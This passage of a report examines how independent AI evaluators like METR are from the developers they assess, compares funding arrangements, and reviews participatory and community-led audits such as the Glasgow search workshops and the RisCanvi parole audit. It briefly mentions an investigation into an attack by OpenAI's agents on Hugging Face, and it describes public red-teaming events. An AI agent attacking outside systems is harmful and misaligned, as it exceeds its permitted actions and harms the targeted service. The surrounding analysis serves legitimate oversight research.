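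To show how the gaps combine, Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation group. Their father, who invested in the company, funds the group through his charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job, and he worries that he would lose the job and any future invitation if his report were harsh. Bak-Coleman thinks no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of this.

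Clause 2.4 of AEF-1 arguably already covers job offers, because it applies to all relevant conflicts, whether or not a prompt mentions them. METR seems to have read it that way, since METR itself published the disclosures that Bak-Coleman uses as the source for the job talks. Under its own policy, Transluce also discloses funding from a developer's immediate competitors and their employees, which the prompts don't cover. But both evaluators wanted to be open, and a checklist is mainly useful for those who would rather not mention something. Adding a question about the past four years would take honest evaluators almost no effort.

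Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The donor most often named is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who, with his wife, Cari Tuna, is the main backer of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a post by Kevin Bass, which Protos had not checked, accusing METR of depending on Moskovitz's Anthropic fortune. It also cites *Forbes*, which reported that the couple had moved Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle and put the donated holding at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a holding of 0.8% would be worth $7.7 billion. If a damning report lowered the company's value by 1%, that holding would lose $77 million, more than the $71 million in new commitments METR had announced over six months.

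Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in a foundation and bring no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive said that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. This answers the suggestion of personal enrichment, though a foundation has more to give away when its shares rise. The link to METR is also weak. METR doesn't name Coefficient among its donors, and the critic SE Gyges, who otherwise argues that METR isn't independent, thinks it has mostly ended its connection to Coefficient. Gyges points to a remaining $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient funded and suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof.

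Shared donors also make evaluators less independent of one another. Coefficient gave the research group Epoch AI about $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. If several organisations with the same main donor agree that a risk is low, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected organisations.

### Whether METR can check Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of the embedded evaluators he wanted and cited bank supervision as a precedent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, citing problems with METR's independence, staffing and authority.

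The most serious charge concerns friendships. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where having lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as a conflict. Gyges also says METR depends on free tokens from AI companies, which normally sell them, and that its supply could be worth millions of dollars.

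Curi reports similar ties to OpenAI. A lead outside investigator of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials argue that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at leading developers are well suited to evaluate their models.

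This defence is partly right. Someone who has never trained a large model will miss things, and a rule against all friendships would exclude most of the people who could do the work. But the defence doesn't explain why people with close ties should write the conclusions. METR could copy the heart associations and let those people explain the data while others decide what it means. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test in METR's conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole field and asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected those companies.

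METR's record is the best evidence against Gyges, because an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have criticised the company's risk reports. METR has done so twice, the second time after Gyges's essay. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report and thought the staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, framing and imprecise questions.

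The record can't show whether unconnected evaluators would have been harsher. In Gujarat, the economists learned how lenient the auditors were only because someone else repeated the measurements. If a second team with no ties to either side rechecked a few randomly chosen evaluations and mostly agreed with the results, METR would have a much better answer to its critics than any disclosure form.

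Gyges notes that METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that more than a tiny fraction of the 35 work on evaluations. That guess looks too low, since METR's website names 25 technical staff, but those staff also study several other developers. Gyges's strongest argument is about authority, since METR is at Anthropic only by invitation. METR's president, Chris Painter, has said that it is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", but the public can't hire METR, dismiss it or make it answer questions.

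Using Accenture instead of METR would replace social ties with commercial ones, but the developer would still decide whom to invite. Bak-Coleman makes the same point about AEF-1, which he says can't address the use of future access to influence current evaluations. No disclosure rule could, because every evaluator who hopes to be invited back has that conflict of interest.

### Who else could choose and pay

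Under several proposals, someone other than the developer would choose the evaluator, pay it, or both. The proposals differ in whom the evaluator would have to satisfy and in how much influence they allow the people a model affects.

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Whom the evaluator answers to | Openings for affected groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | The fund | The fund's board | Seats and a budget for commissions, if the fund's rules provide them |
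| Assignment by a public body | A regulator, perhaps by lot | The regulator | Petitions, hearings or seats on an advisory panel |
| Government institute | Nobody: the institute's staff do the work | Ministers, and through them parliament | Pressure on members of parliament; seats only if ministers create them |
| Insurer | The insurer | The insurer | No seats, but their claims for damages affect the premium |
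| Audit oversight board | Whoever commissions an accredited auditor | The client, and the board as licensing body | Seats on the board, and complaints that lead to audits |

Koivula and Tlaie describe a pooled levy in which each leading developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, rotate them after a set period, and run a protected channel for reporting interference. An independent non-profit would administer the fund with input from industry and civil society.

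This fund resembles the central payment in Gujarat and looks like the most practical change while contributions remain voluntary. It is weakest at the start, because Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to convene the founding members and supply the first money. A company that dislikes the fund's evaluators could also stop contributing or refuse them access. Civil society would give "input" but would not vote on which evaluator gets the job.

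A public body could use a legal power to assign evaluators, as the regulator and the economists did in Gujarat, which would make it harder for developers to refuse. The body would need enough expertise to tell a good evaluator from a bad one. The European AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators and published a report on it (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

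Governments can also employ evaluators themselves. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute don't rely on clients or fees, and a parliamentary committee can question the minister responsible for them. But their work depends on political priorities, as the institute showed when it removed bias from its remit in 2025. Government bodies may also aim to promote AI adoption. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes outside evaluators as crucial to the "trusted adoption" of advanced AI. That is a reasonable aim for a ministry, but it does little for a patient who would rather the hospital had not adopted the technology. And where no law requires developers to give evaluators access, a government institute needs their permission, as METR does.

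Insurers have a reason to want accurate evaluations, because they pay when something goes wrong. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a fatal boiler explosion in 1865, after which more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. They suggest that AI insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that pass a credible assessment, but concede that AI risks could be too systemic and global to insure as easily as cars, and that the scheme would need strong liability laws. Insurers will also care only about harms that lead to successful claims. If the woman in the invented hospital case could not prove who was at fault for her five-hour wait, her injury would cost the insurer nothing, and its evaluator would have little reason to test for it. Insurance would also not be free of the field's social ties. Rajiv Dattani, who co-founded the Artificial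 Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a METR board member and its former chief operating officer.

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho proposed an audit oversight board, drawing on how finance, environmental protection and medicine organise their audits. The board would accredit AI auditors and hold them to professional standards, much as an American board created after the Enron scandal inspects and disciplines the accountants who audit public companies. They also proposed a national system for reporting incidents, so that harm to people could influence what auditors examine.

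An oversight board would discourage lax AI audits, as the rechecks did in Gujarat, because an auditor that passed everything could lose its licence. Developers might still be able to choose their auditors, though. American companies still pick and pay their accountants, under the supervision of a committee of their own directors. But Raji and her co-authors are mainly interested in auditors who have no contract with the company, and accreditation would help these auditors argue that a developer could trust them with confidential records. Unlike the other arrangements, the incident system also gives affected people a way to start an investigation without first finding the money for one.

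These arrangements can be combined. A levy could pay auditors accredited by an oversight board, and the levy's rules could reserve a share of the money for evaluations that affected groups commission. A tenth of a $50 million annual contribution would be $5 million. A patients' association could spend part of that on testing whether a chatbot recognises emergencies when people describe them in unusual ways. The evaluators would then have to report to the patients who asked for the test and answer questions about their findings.

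## Participatory evaluation: how affected people can shape a test

A patients' association could use its own money to commission a test of a hospital chatbot, but its members would still have to turn what they know into questions, test cases and judgements that an evaluator can use. Participatory evaluation covers the ways of doing this, from a single workshop to a vote on whether a system goes into use. Organisers tend to call all of these participation, so it helps to measure how much power each one gives participants.

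### Arnstein's ladder

The usual measure of participation comes from city planning. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much control residents have over the outcome. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials hold meetings to win residents over or to correct their attitudes. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein grouped as tokenism, residents hear about a plan, comment on it, or get a few seats on a board that can outvote them. On the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, residents negotiate decisions with officials, hold the deciding votes, or run the programme themselves.

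The ladder measures control over a decision. A workshop that people enjoy and learn a lot from still belongs on the consultation rung if the organiser can ignore what they say.

AI projects sometimes sit near the bottom of Arnstein's ladder. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, cite a review that found researchers trying to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them, which is close to what Arnstein meant by therapy. They propose a shorter ladder, in which people must first know enough to decide whether to take part, then be free to agree or refuse, before they can shape the outcome. The woman in the invented hospital case might not reach the first rung, since she arrives in pain and may not know that the chatbot's assessment determines how long she waits.

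Higher levels of participation take more time and money, and not every test needs them. *Reality Check* (2025) describes a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, in which a project team identifies the groups most likely to suffer harm. The team then sets their level of involvement, from informing them to empowering them, in proportion to the risk. Matching involvement to risk is reasonable, but the team that estimates the risk also decides how much power to share, so it has a reason to underestimate the risk.

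In a test of the hospital's chatbot, patients could contribute at every stage:

| Stage | What patients could add | A method | What would give them power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Whether a chatbot should sort patients at all | An advisory board | A vote on the test plan |
| Defining harm | Harms missing from hospital records, such as giving up and going home | Workshops | A right to add harms to the list |
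| Writing test cases | The words that people in pain really use | Red-teaming events, end-user audits | A rule that the evaluator runs their cases |
| Judging outputs | Whether a reply makes sense to a frightened person | Ratings and reports after use | Ratings that count towards the score |
| Setting thresholds | How many false alarms are worth one emergency caught | Deliberative polling | A threshold that binds the hospital |
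| Interpreting results | Why the chatbot fails one group more than others | Debriefings | A right to publish a dissenting reading |
| Deciding what follows | Conditions for using the chatbot, or reasons to refuse it | Seats on the purchasing committee | A veto |

### Scoping and defining harm

Participation typically starts after other people have defined the problem and the criteria for success, according to *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026), a proposal for basing AI design on the experience of minoritized communities. For example, patients who join after a hospital has ordered a chatbot can help test how well it sorts people, but they are too late to ask whether an extra nurse would help them more.

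An American project on homelessness gave people more say. *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science* describes how researchers revised an algorithm that ranks homeless people for housing so that it would capture the vulnerabilities of Black people more accurately. Frontline workers and Black people who had been homeless held decision-making roles on the advisory board and in the project's core group. The method also included points at which their concerns would force a revision. This looks like partnership, but the algorithm already existed, so the participants did not make the original choice to rank people by a score.

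Defining harm is easier to open to affected people, because they can do it in an afternoon. PHAWM, a British research project, develops methods that let people without AI expertise audit AI systems. One of its studies, *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026), describes three workshops held at the University of Glasgow in late 2025. The researchers recruited through campus posters and mailing lists, chose 21 of 32 applicants, and paid each participant £40 for two and a half hours. Participants wrote down what mattered to them in search results, then used a search engine the researchers had built on a copy of Wikipedia. It had two ranking methods, one that matches keywords and a neural network that reorders the results by meaning.

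For the query "famous doctor", the keyword method scored 0.09 and the neural method scored 1 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a search engine puts relevant results first. But participants noticed that the doctors in the neural method's results were mostly dead, male and European. They also described how rankings like this could affect people. The researchers sorted these concerns into four groups: misinformation and misplaced trust, missing perspectives, faults in the system's infrastructure such as having no way to report a bad result, and wider social effects such as polarisation.

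Rezk and colleagues argue that participants can reveal harms that expert audits overlook. Their study can't establish this, because no expert team audited the same engine, and computer scientists already measure how fairly rankings treat different groups. The study is better evidence that users want more than a fair ranking. Participants wanted to correct or contest results, and one compared the filters that the researchers offered to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". The participants had little power, because the researchers chose the queries and owned the engine, so there was no operator whose decisions participants could influence.

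### Writing test cases

Experts can only test for problems they have thought of. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues tried to get around this by letting ordinary users lead an audit of an entire system. With their tool, IndieLabel, a user rates the toxicity of a few online comments. The tool uses these ratings to predict how the user would rate a much larger set, and shows where the predictions differ from the scores of Perspective API, a widely used content-moderation program. The user then forms a hypothesis, gathers examples and writes a report.

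Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool. They found problems that expert audits had already documented and others that had received less attention. For example, Perspective API missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. The tool predicts most of the user's opinions, so a wrong prediction can look like a fault in the system under audit. Lam told Stanford HAI that the aim was for people to make broad claims about a system "so that they can convince developers the problem deserves their attention". Users can therefore choose what to investigate, but they are still only consulted if they have to convince a developer to act.

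Public red teaming brings in many more people. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a large computer security conference, tried to make leading developers' language models misbehave. The White House had announced the event in May. Adversarial Nibbler, a competition that began in July 2023, collected prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. In February 2024, organisers in Greenwood, a neighbourhood of Tulsa, Oklahoma, held an event where people attacked models and also tried them out for everyday uses in Black communities.

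Developers and participants can want different things from these events. A developer wants failures it can fix, ideally as a list of prompts and bad answers. Some organisers and participants also want people to understand the technology and debate where it belongs. A list of prompts would leave out, for example, artists' complaint that developers trained image generators on their work without consent or payment. One student who took part in a competition worried that the companies were collecting valuable data while appearing generous. A participant in Greenwood thought the event was too advanced for the beginners there. Like users who click a chatbot's thumbs-down button, contributors may also never learn whether the developer changed anything.

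A company can find testers more cheaply on crowdwork platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a paper about designing auditing tools with educators in Hawai'i, warns that crowdwork may not produce the best results. A teacher in Hilo might notice subtle errors in a chatbot's account of Hawaiian history that an anonymous worker on another continent would probably miss.

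### Judging outputs and setting thresholds

Whether an answer is good depends partly on what the person wanted from it. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) gave 26 American college students a browser extension for reporting on their ChatGPT conversations over two weeks. In each report, a student described the conversation, its purpose and how it went, rated it from 1 to 5, and linked to the transcript. The average rating was 4.19, yet the students failed to achieve their goal 23.1% of the time. Longer conversations failed 2.5 times as often as single exchanges, so a company that treats long conversations as a sign of engagement may be counting some failed conversations as successful.

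The students chose which conversations to submit, so the 23.1% doesn't measure ChatGPT's general failure rate. More usefully, the results show that an average rating can hide many failures that appear when somebody asks about the purpose. The students set their own definition of success and could delete their reports at any time, but the researchers wrote the form and OpenAI had no duty to respond. An organised group could have more control because the software is public and lets a community substitute its own questions.

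People can also be poor judges. In the last task at Glasgow, the researchers tampered with one search result by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of the biography of a woman named Helen Keaney. This pushed the page from 17th place into the top five for a search on Tylenol, a painkiller. The researchers showed only five results, to make the odd one easier to spot. Although the participants had come to audit a search engine, they accepted the list at first and became suspicious only after several prompts from the facilitators. Rezk and colleagues think the participants trusted the neural method because it had done well earlier.

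Panel members are good witnesses to harms they experience, but they may miss an attack designed to look convincing. An evaluator could plant a few known faults in every session, as the Glasgow team did, and publish how many the panel caught. Readers would then know how much to trust a panel that finds no problems.

Thresholds are different because technical skill cannot settle where to set them. In the invented hospital case, the more cautious setting would catch 6 more emergencies among 1,000 patients and wrongly send 138 more people to the front of the queue, or 23 extra false alarms for each additional emergency caught. Former patients can judge whether catching those emergencies justifies the false alarms at least as well as the hospital's managers can, and they have less reason to care about the extra staff time.

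Nesta's *How to manage AI risks* describes a way to ask such questions. Nesta, a British research foundation, wanted to create an AI Safety Label for tools that aid organisations use. The label would combine a technical review, an assessment of the organisation and the views of people who had lived through a crisis. In November 2024, Nesta staff and a local facilitator held two workshops with 24 residents of Antakya, a Turkish city that earthquakes had devastated the year before. The residents discussed a Red Cross tool that identifies damaged buildings from satellite images. If the tool underestimates the damage in a neighbourhood, people there may get less than their share of aid.

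The method, deliberative polling, gives people information and time to discuss it before they vote. The residents watched short animations about the tool and its limitations, questioned experts and talked about their own experience of the earthquake. In the polls, 92% were positive about using the tool locally. The safeguards they most wanted were staff training and continued monitoring of the tool's effects. Residents also compared the tool with human assessors, who, one resident pointed out, might be less accurate after a disaster because it affects them too.

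If all 24 voted, 92% is 22 people. Even in a random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval would run from 74% to 98%. The result also depends heavily on how fairly the animations described the risks, and the technical evaluation came from the Red Cross, which had developed the tool. But the workshops showed that people with little formal education can discuss a specific AI system and attach sensible conditions to its use.

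Nesta put the residents' views and a final recommendation into a prototype label. The aid workers it consulted liked the idea of accountability to communities, but couldn't see their organisations signing up without strong support from donors or pilots led by the big agencies. So far, Nesta has only consulted residents and published the result. If donors refused to fund tools without a good label, the residents' verdict would affect which tools get funded.

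### Interpreting results and deciding what follows

Suppose the chatbot misses more emergencies among older patients. An engineer might blame their complicated medical histories and suggest collecting more medical data. The patients might say that they play down pain because they don't want to be a nuisance, which suggests having the chatbot ask a follow-up question. An evaluator will probably test only the first explanation unless they spend an afternoon talking to patients.

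Explaining a result doesn't give anyone control over the response to it. A practitioner in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group and reported them to management. The practitioner summed up the managers' attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". Evidence from users can still help employees who want to fix a problem. Three of the 12 practitioners in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) had involved users on their own initiative to strengthen their case for fairness inside the company.

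The Federation of American Scientists proposes permanent representatives for people subject to AI decisions, modeled on the patient representatives at the Food and Drug Administration, the American medicines regulator. It wants the General Services Administration, which does much of the US government's buying, to run a pilot. A representative could object while an agency was still free to reject a system. But if the representative could only advise, Arnstein would call the arrangement placation.

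A less demanding way to share power is to agree on the consequences of a test before anyone sees the results. The hospital and a panel of patients could sign a plan that keeps the chatbot off if it misses more than one emergency in 50. That would be a partnership, because the hospital could no longer decide alone that a bad result was good enough.

### The scientific case

Committing in advance also has a scientific purpose. In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (*PNAS*), Matias and Price (2025) use the term "equipoise" for a situation in which people who disagree or are uncertain commit to a shared process and accept its outcome. They list equipoise as one of five parts of a quantitative evaluation that public involvement can improve, along with measurement, explanation, inference and interpretation.

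Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that analyses data on human rights violations. Price writes in HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025) that many scientists think participation is ethically right but fear it will make their results worse. The article argues that it often makes them better.

The benefit of involving affected people is easiest to see in measurement. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) gives the example of using healthcare costs to measure health. Costs fall when patients stop going to the doctor or miss screening tests, so an AI system could seem to be making people healthier while they got sicker. Patients and their doctors are well placed to notice this. On inference, where a system can carry a bias in old data into new predictions, HRDAG cites its work with the American Civil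 Liberties Union on a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania.

One example comes from Chicago, where for years the police published only their own summaries of complaints against officers. The Invisible Institute, a local non-profit, sued, and in 2020 a judge ordered the police to release the full text. The institute organised hundreds of volunteers to read and categorise complaints by hand, and data scientists trained a model on these categories to sort the rest. Police summaries had often played down the complaints. Some that volunteers classed as sexual assault or rape appeared in the summaries as something more routine, such as an improper search. The volunteers also noticed many complaints that officers had not responded to missing-person reports, and this led to an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

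Matias and Price address common concerns about participation, including subjectivity, reliability, whether the findings generalise, and logistics. They draw on research on participatory science and case studies from healthcare, policing and social media. The Chicago project suggests how some of their answers work. The volunteers' categories were subjective, but so were those of the police department, which had a motive to choose mild ones. Publishing the full complaints let other people check both sets of categories.

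To measure reliability, researchers can have several volunteers label the same complaint independently and report how often they agree, as Reuel and colleagues did for their scorers. But disagreement can reflect a real difference between groups rather than a mistake. If older and younger patients consistently disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is reassuring, an average of their ratings would describe neither group, so the evaluator should report each group's ratings separately.

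A small group cannot show how common a problem is, but it can supply a hypothesis for a larger test to check beyond the group. In Chicago, volunteers worked out what the categories should capture, and the model applied them to a much larger set of complaints. An evaluator could likewise ask ten patients how they would describe a heart attack, turn their answers into several hundred test cases, and measure the failure rate.

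Even so, the claim that "the data are clear" is too strong. The article is a perspective by two supporters of participation who draw partly on their own projects, and projects that went well are more likely to be used as examples. The Chicago project is good evidence that volunteers improved a measurement, but they were using AI to examine the police, so it is only indirect evidence about safety tests of AI. A direct test would compare the findings of two teams evaluating the same system, one with affected people and one without.

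### How often affected people have influence

Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who work on AI. Of these, 32% said that their system affected people who don't use it, but only 11% had involved any such people. The gap was wider for the general public, at 28% and 4%. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve it. Far more practitioners, 58%, had involved typical users, probably because a product has to satisfy its users to sell.

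Involvement also came late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which happen when a company can still adjust the interface but has already decided what the system is for. None of the ten practitioners the researchers interviewed had set a system's objectives together with its users or other people it affected.

This is far from what official guidance recommends. In the 56 guidance documents Kallina and colleagues read, 26 of the 29 organisations recommended involvement as a way to rebalance decision-making power. Only 11% of the practitioners gave a similar reason for involving anyone. The survey covers AI development in general, not safety evaluation, and most respondents came from a platform that pays people to answer surveys. But the interviewees seemed unusually keen on participation, so a more typical group might have done even less.

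Academic projects show a milder version of the same pattern. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), which reviews how participatory AI projects recruit, counts 24 papers that involved people who use a system's decisions and 14 that involved people who are subject to them. In child welfare, social workers would be in the first group and parents in the second.

Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, mapped 131 participatory AI projects and found more encouraging results than the survey did. People participated most often in formulating the problem (85 projects), governance (72) and evaluation (57), and much less often in training a model (16). Communities led 39 of the projects. The results differ largely because Mushkani included only projects whose public documents described a way for participants to influence decisions, and most of these were public, civic or humanitarian. The map therefore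 shows where people have influence in projects that offer some, while the survey shows how seldom commercial teams involve people outside their market.

Even in this favourable sample, Mushkani classed only 6 of the 131 projects as participatory audits and 3 as co-governance. The map is also incomplete. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and the United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the projects.

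### Tokenism and unpaid work

Critics think participation can do damage, which makes its low influence more concerning. Mona Sloane and three colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first circulated in 2020. They warned of "participation-washing", in which a company uses a community's involvement to make a product look legitimate. They also pointed out that machine learning already relies on a great deal of unacknowledged work. Mushkani summarises the wider criticism as a worry that communities supply data or legitimacy and get no real influence or benefit in return.

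Pay in the experiments varied a lot. The Glasgow participants earned £16 an hour. The students who tested ChatGPT entered a raffle for six $50 gift cards, which comes to about $1.46 for each of their 206 reports. Raffles are common in student research, but a company would pay consultants far more for the same information.

Paying people properly addresses the complaint about labour, but to address the one about legitimacy, organisers would also have to say in advance which decision the participants can change. Mushkani proposes that any project claiming to be participatory should record, at a minimum, who took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced and how their input reached those decisions. If a developer's system card mentioned a workshop with patients but omitted the last two items, readers would know to give the workshop little weight. Consultation can still be worthwhile,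 since patients can find real faults without having a vote, but the developer shouldn't present their help as approval.

### Who may speak for a group

Nobody elected the 24 residents of Antakya, and a patients' association mostly hears from people well enough to attend its meetings. Members of a group also disagree. A patient who once waited five hours with a heart attack may want the opposite chatbot setting from one who waited five hours behind people with false alarms. With a general-purpose model, it is hard even to say who belongs to the group. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is a stakeholder once an AI system is public-facing.

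Who should take part depends on what the participants are there to do. To discover harms, an evaluator should look for people with unusual or bad experiences, even if they aren't typical. To set a threshold, it should choose people by lot from everyone the system could affect, with extra places for small groups that would otherwise have one member or none. It should also publish the split in the votes, because a 13 to 11 result shows much less agreement than a unanimous one. The selection will never be perfect, but the developer's staff, who set the threshold now, are not a representative sample of patients either.

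### Expertise and cost

AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* acknowledges that users often lack the computing skills, time and resources to investigate an algorithm. The American journalist Walter Lippmann made a similar point about citizens in the 1920s, arguing that modern life was too complicated for ordinary people to have an informed opinion on every public question. The philosopher John Dewey replied that citizens need to be able to judge what experts' findings mean for their common concerns, but don't need to carry out the investigations themselves.

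Dewey's division of labour fits the evidence well. The Glasgow participants missed the tampered result, which an engineer could have found by inspecting the text, but they could say what a good ranking should look like. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (2024), which draws on research into data privacy in rural Togo, recommends that evaluators list the experts they have, including people whose expertise comes from experience, and then look for those who are missing. Under this approach, a cardiologist and a former heart patient would each answer the questions they know most about.

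Time is a bigger obstacle to participatory evaluation than money. The Glasgow participants cost £840 in total, and the researchers' own time must have cost far more. But recruiting people, explaining the system and holding several sessions can take months, and a developer may release a new model in the meantime. Evaluators can save some of that time by keeping a standing panel and rerunning its test cases on each new version. The panel would need to meet again only when the results changed or the model gained a new use.

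### Local knowledge and global models

Antakya's residents judged one tool for one purpose in their own city. The developer of a general-purpose model serves people in thousands of cities for purposes it can't list, so it could not hold a workshop for each city and purpose. A rule that suits one place may also do harm in another. A hospital with plenty of doctors can handle 23 false alarms for each emergency caught, but that may be too many for a rural clinic with one nurse.

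Much of this difficulty goes away if affected people take part where an organisation puts the model to use. The hospital knows who its patients are, can invite them, and can change the setting or switch the chatbot off. Other organisations can then reuse the test cases, even if the thresholds don't suit them. If patients in Glasgow write 200 descriptions of chest pain in local speech, a developer can add them to its own tests, and hospitals elsewhere can use the same method to write their own.

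Some decisions are beyond any local panel. A hospital can't retrain the model, so if the developer has made it too reluctant to discuss symptoms, every hospital that buys it has the same problem. Patients' groups from several countries could complain to the developer together, but the developer would still decide whether to change the model.

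## Audits that affected groups run from outside

Patients can join a hospital's own test of its chatbot only if the hospital or the developer invites them. Without an invitation, they can still study what the chatbot does once it is in use. Such a study is called a community-led audit when affected people start or steer it. Much of the detailed evidence on these audits comes from the Eticas Foundation in Spain, which published a guide to them in 2026, based on cases from four countries over nearly a decade.

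### How to examine a system without access

Sometimes the best method is to ask for records. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, obtained official figures on OASys, which scores the risk that people in England and Wales will reoffend. The figures showed that staff had completed 9,420 assessments in one week. Other investigators rely on leaks. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, used a leaked report and US government test data to audit software that estimates people's ages from their faces.

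Affected people can also produce new evidence. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, ranks methods by how much the community does, from acting out scripted experiments to merely advising a programmer. Patients could use the main methods on the invented hospital chatbot like this:

| Method | What patients could do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Records request | Ask a public hospital for its contract, test results and complaints | Anything the hospital never wrote down |
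| Donated data | Pool transcripts of their own conversations | Whether the donors are typical patients |
| Paired test accounts | Describe the same chest pain as a 35-year-old and as a 75-year-old | Whether real patients talk like the script |
| Repeated queries | Enter the same symptoms 200 times over a month | Whether the developer changed the model in between |
| Interviews | Ask nurses when they overrule the chatbot | How often the chatbot is wrong |
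| Reverse engineering | Compare many answers to infer which details raise the urgency | Whether a different rule would give the same answers |

Sending two hundred made-up heart attack cases to the chatbot in a working emergency department could delay real patients, so the group would need a test copy or a public version of the same chatbot. If it used the public version, it would also have to know that this version behaves like the hospital's, which is hard to check from outside.

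Outside audits can find instances of bias, put pressure on developers to fix them, and help regulators and the public ask better questions. They can't conclusively assess a whole system, as Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) acknowledges.

### The parole algorithm in Catalonia

Eticas divides an audit into nine steps, and six of them come before anyone collects data. Its 2024 audit of RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, shows what those steps involve.

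The audit responded to gaps in oversight. An official told AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, that nobody outside the government had audited RisCanvi in its first eleven years. According to its article, *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, the justice department had no statistics on how well the tool worked for women or foreigners.

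Next, the auditors had to understand how prisons use the program. Staff interview inmates every six months and record up to 43 risk factors, such as education and history of violence. The program then rates the inmate's risk of reoffending as low, medium or high, along with other risks such as self-harm. About 100 staff members, called validators, decide whether to accept the ratings. Officials use the results in decisions about parole and temporary leave, and they stress that a high rating doesn't by itself keep anyone in prison.

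Eticas had little public data, so it needed people who knew the prisons. It partnered with Irídia, a Catalan group that defends inmates' rights. Irídia identified whom to interview, built trust and conducted the interviews. The partners decided to combine interviews about how RisCanvi works in practice with a statistical comparison using public data.

The interviewees included inmates, a validator, prison psychologists and lawyers. Inmates knew least about the tool, although it affected them most, and prison workers did not feel able to contradict its ratings. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* reports that staff changed the result in fewer than 5% of cases. The interviews make deference a more likely explanation for at least some of this agreement, although it could also mean that the ratings are usually sensible, since staff and software use much the same information.

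Eticas used data on 3,600 prisoners released in 2015 for the statistical part of its audit, according to *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024). The figure of 7,713 prisoners associated with the audit is roughly how many people RisCanvi affected as of 2022, not the number of cases Eticas studied.

Eticas concluded that RisCanvi was neither reliable nor fair enough for its purpose. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, the psychologist who led its design, replied that it reduces mistakes about whom to release, as intended, and has changed substantially since 2015. The justice department did not answer Euronews' questions before publication.

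### Whether the algorithm's results were random

The 2026 guide describes RisCanvi's results as statistically random. In its own summary of the audit, Eticas makes a weaker claim, that reverse engineering revealed "arbitrary correlations between risk factors". Correlations between factors can look arbitrary even if the final rating has some predictive value. Eticas also didn't have the department's full records, so it used proxy data, which can be too rough to show a real pattern.

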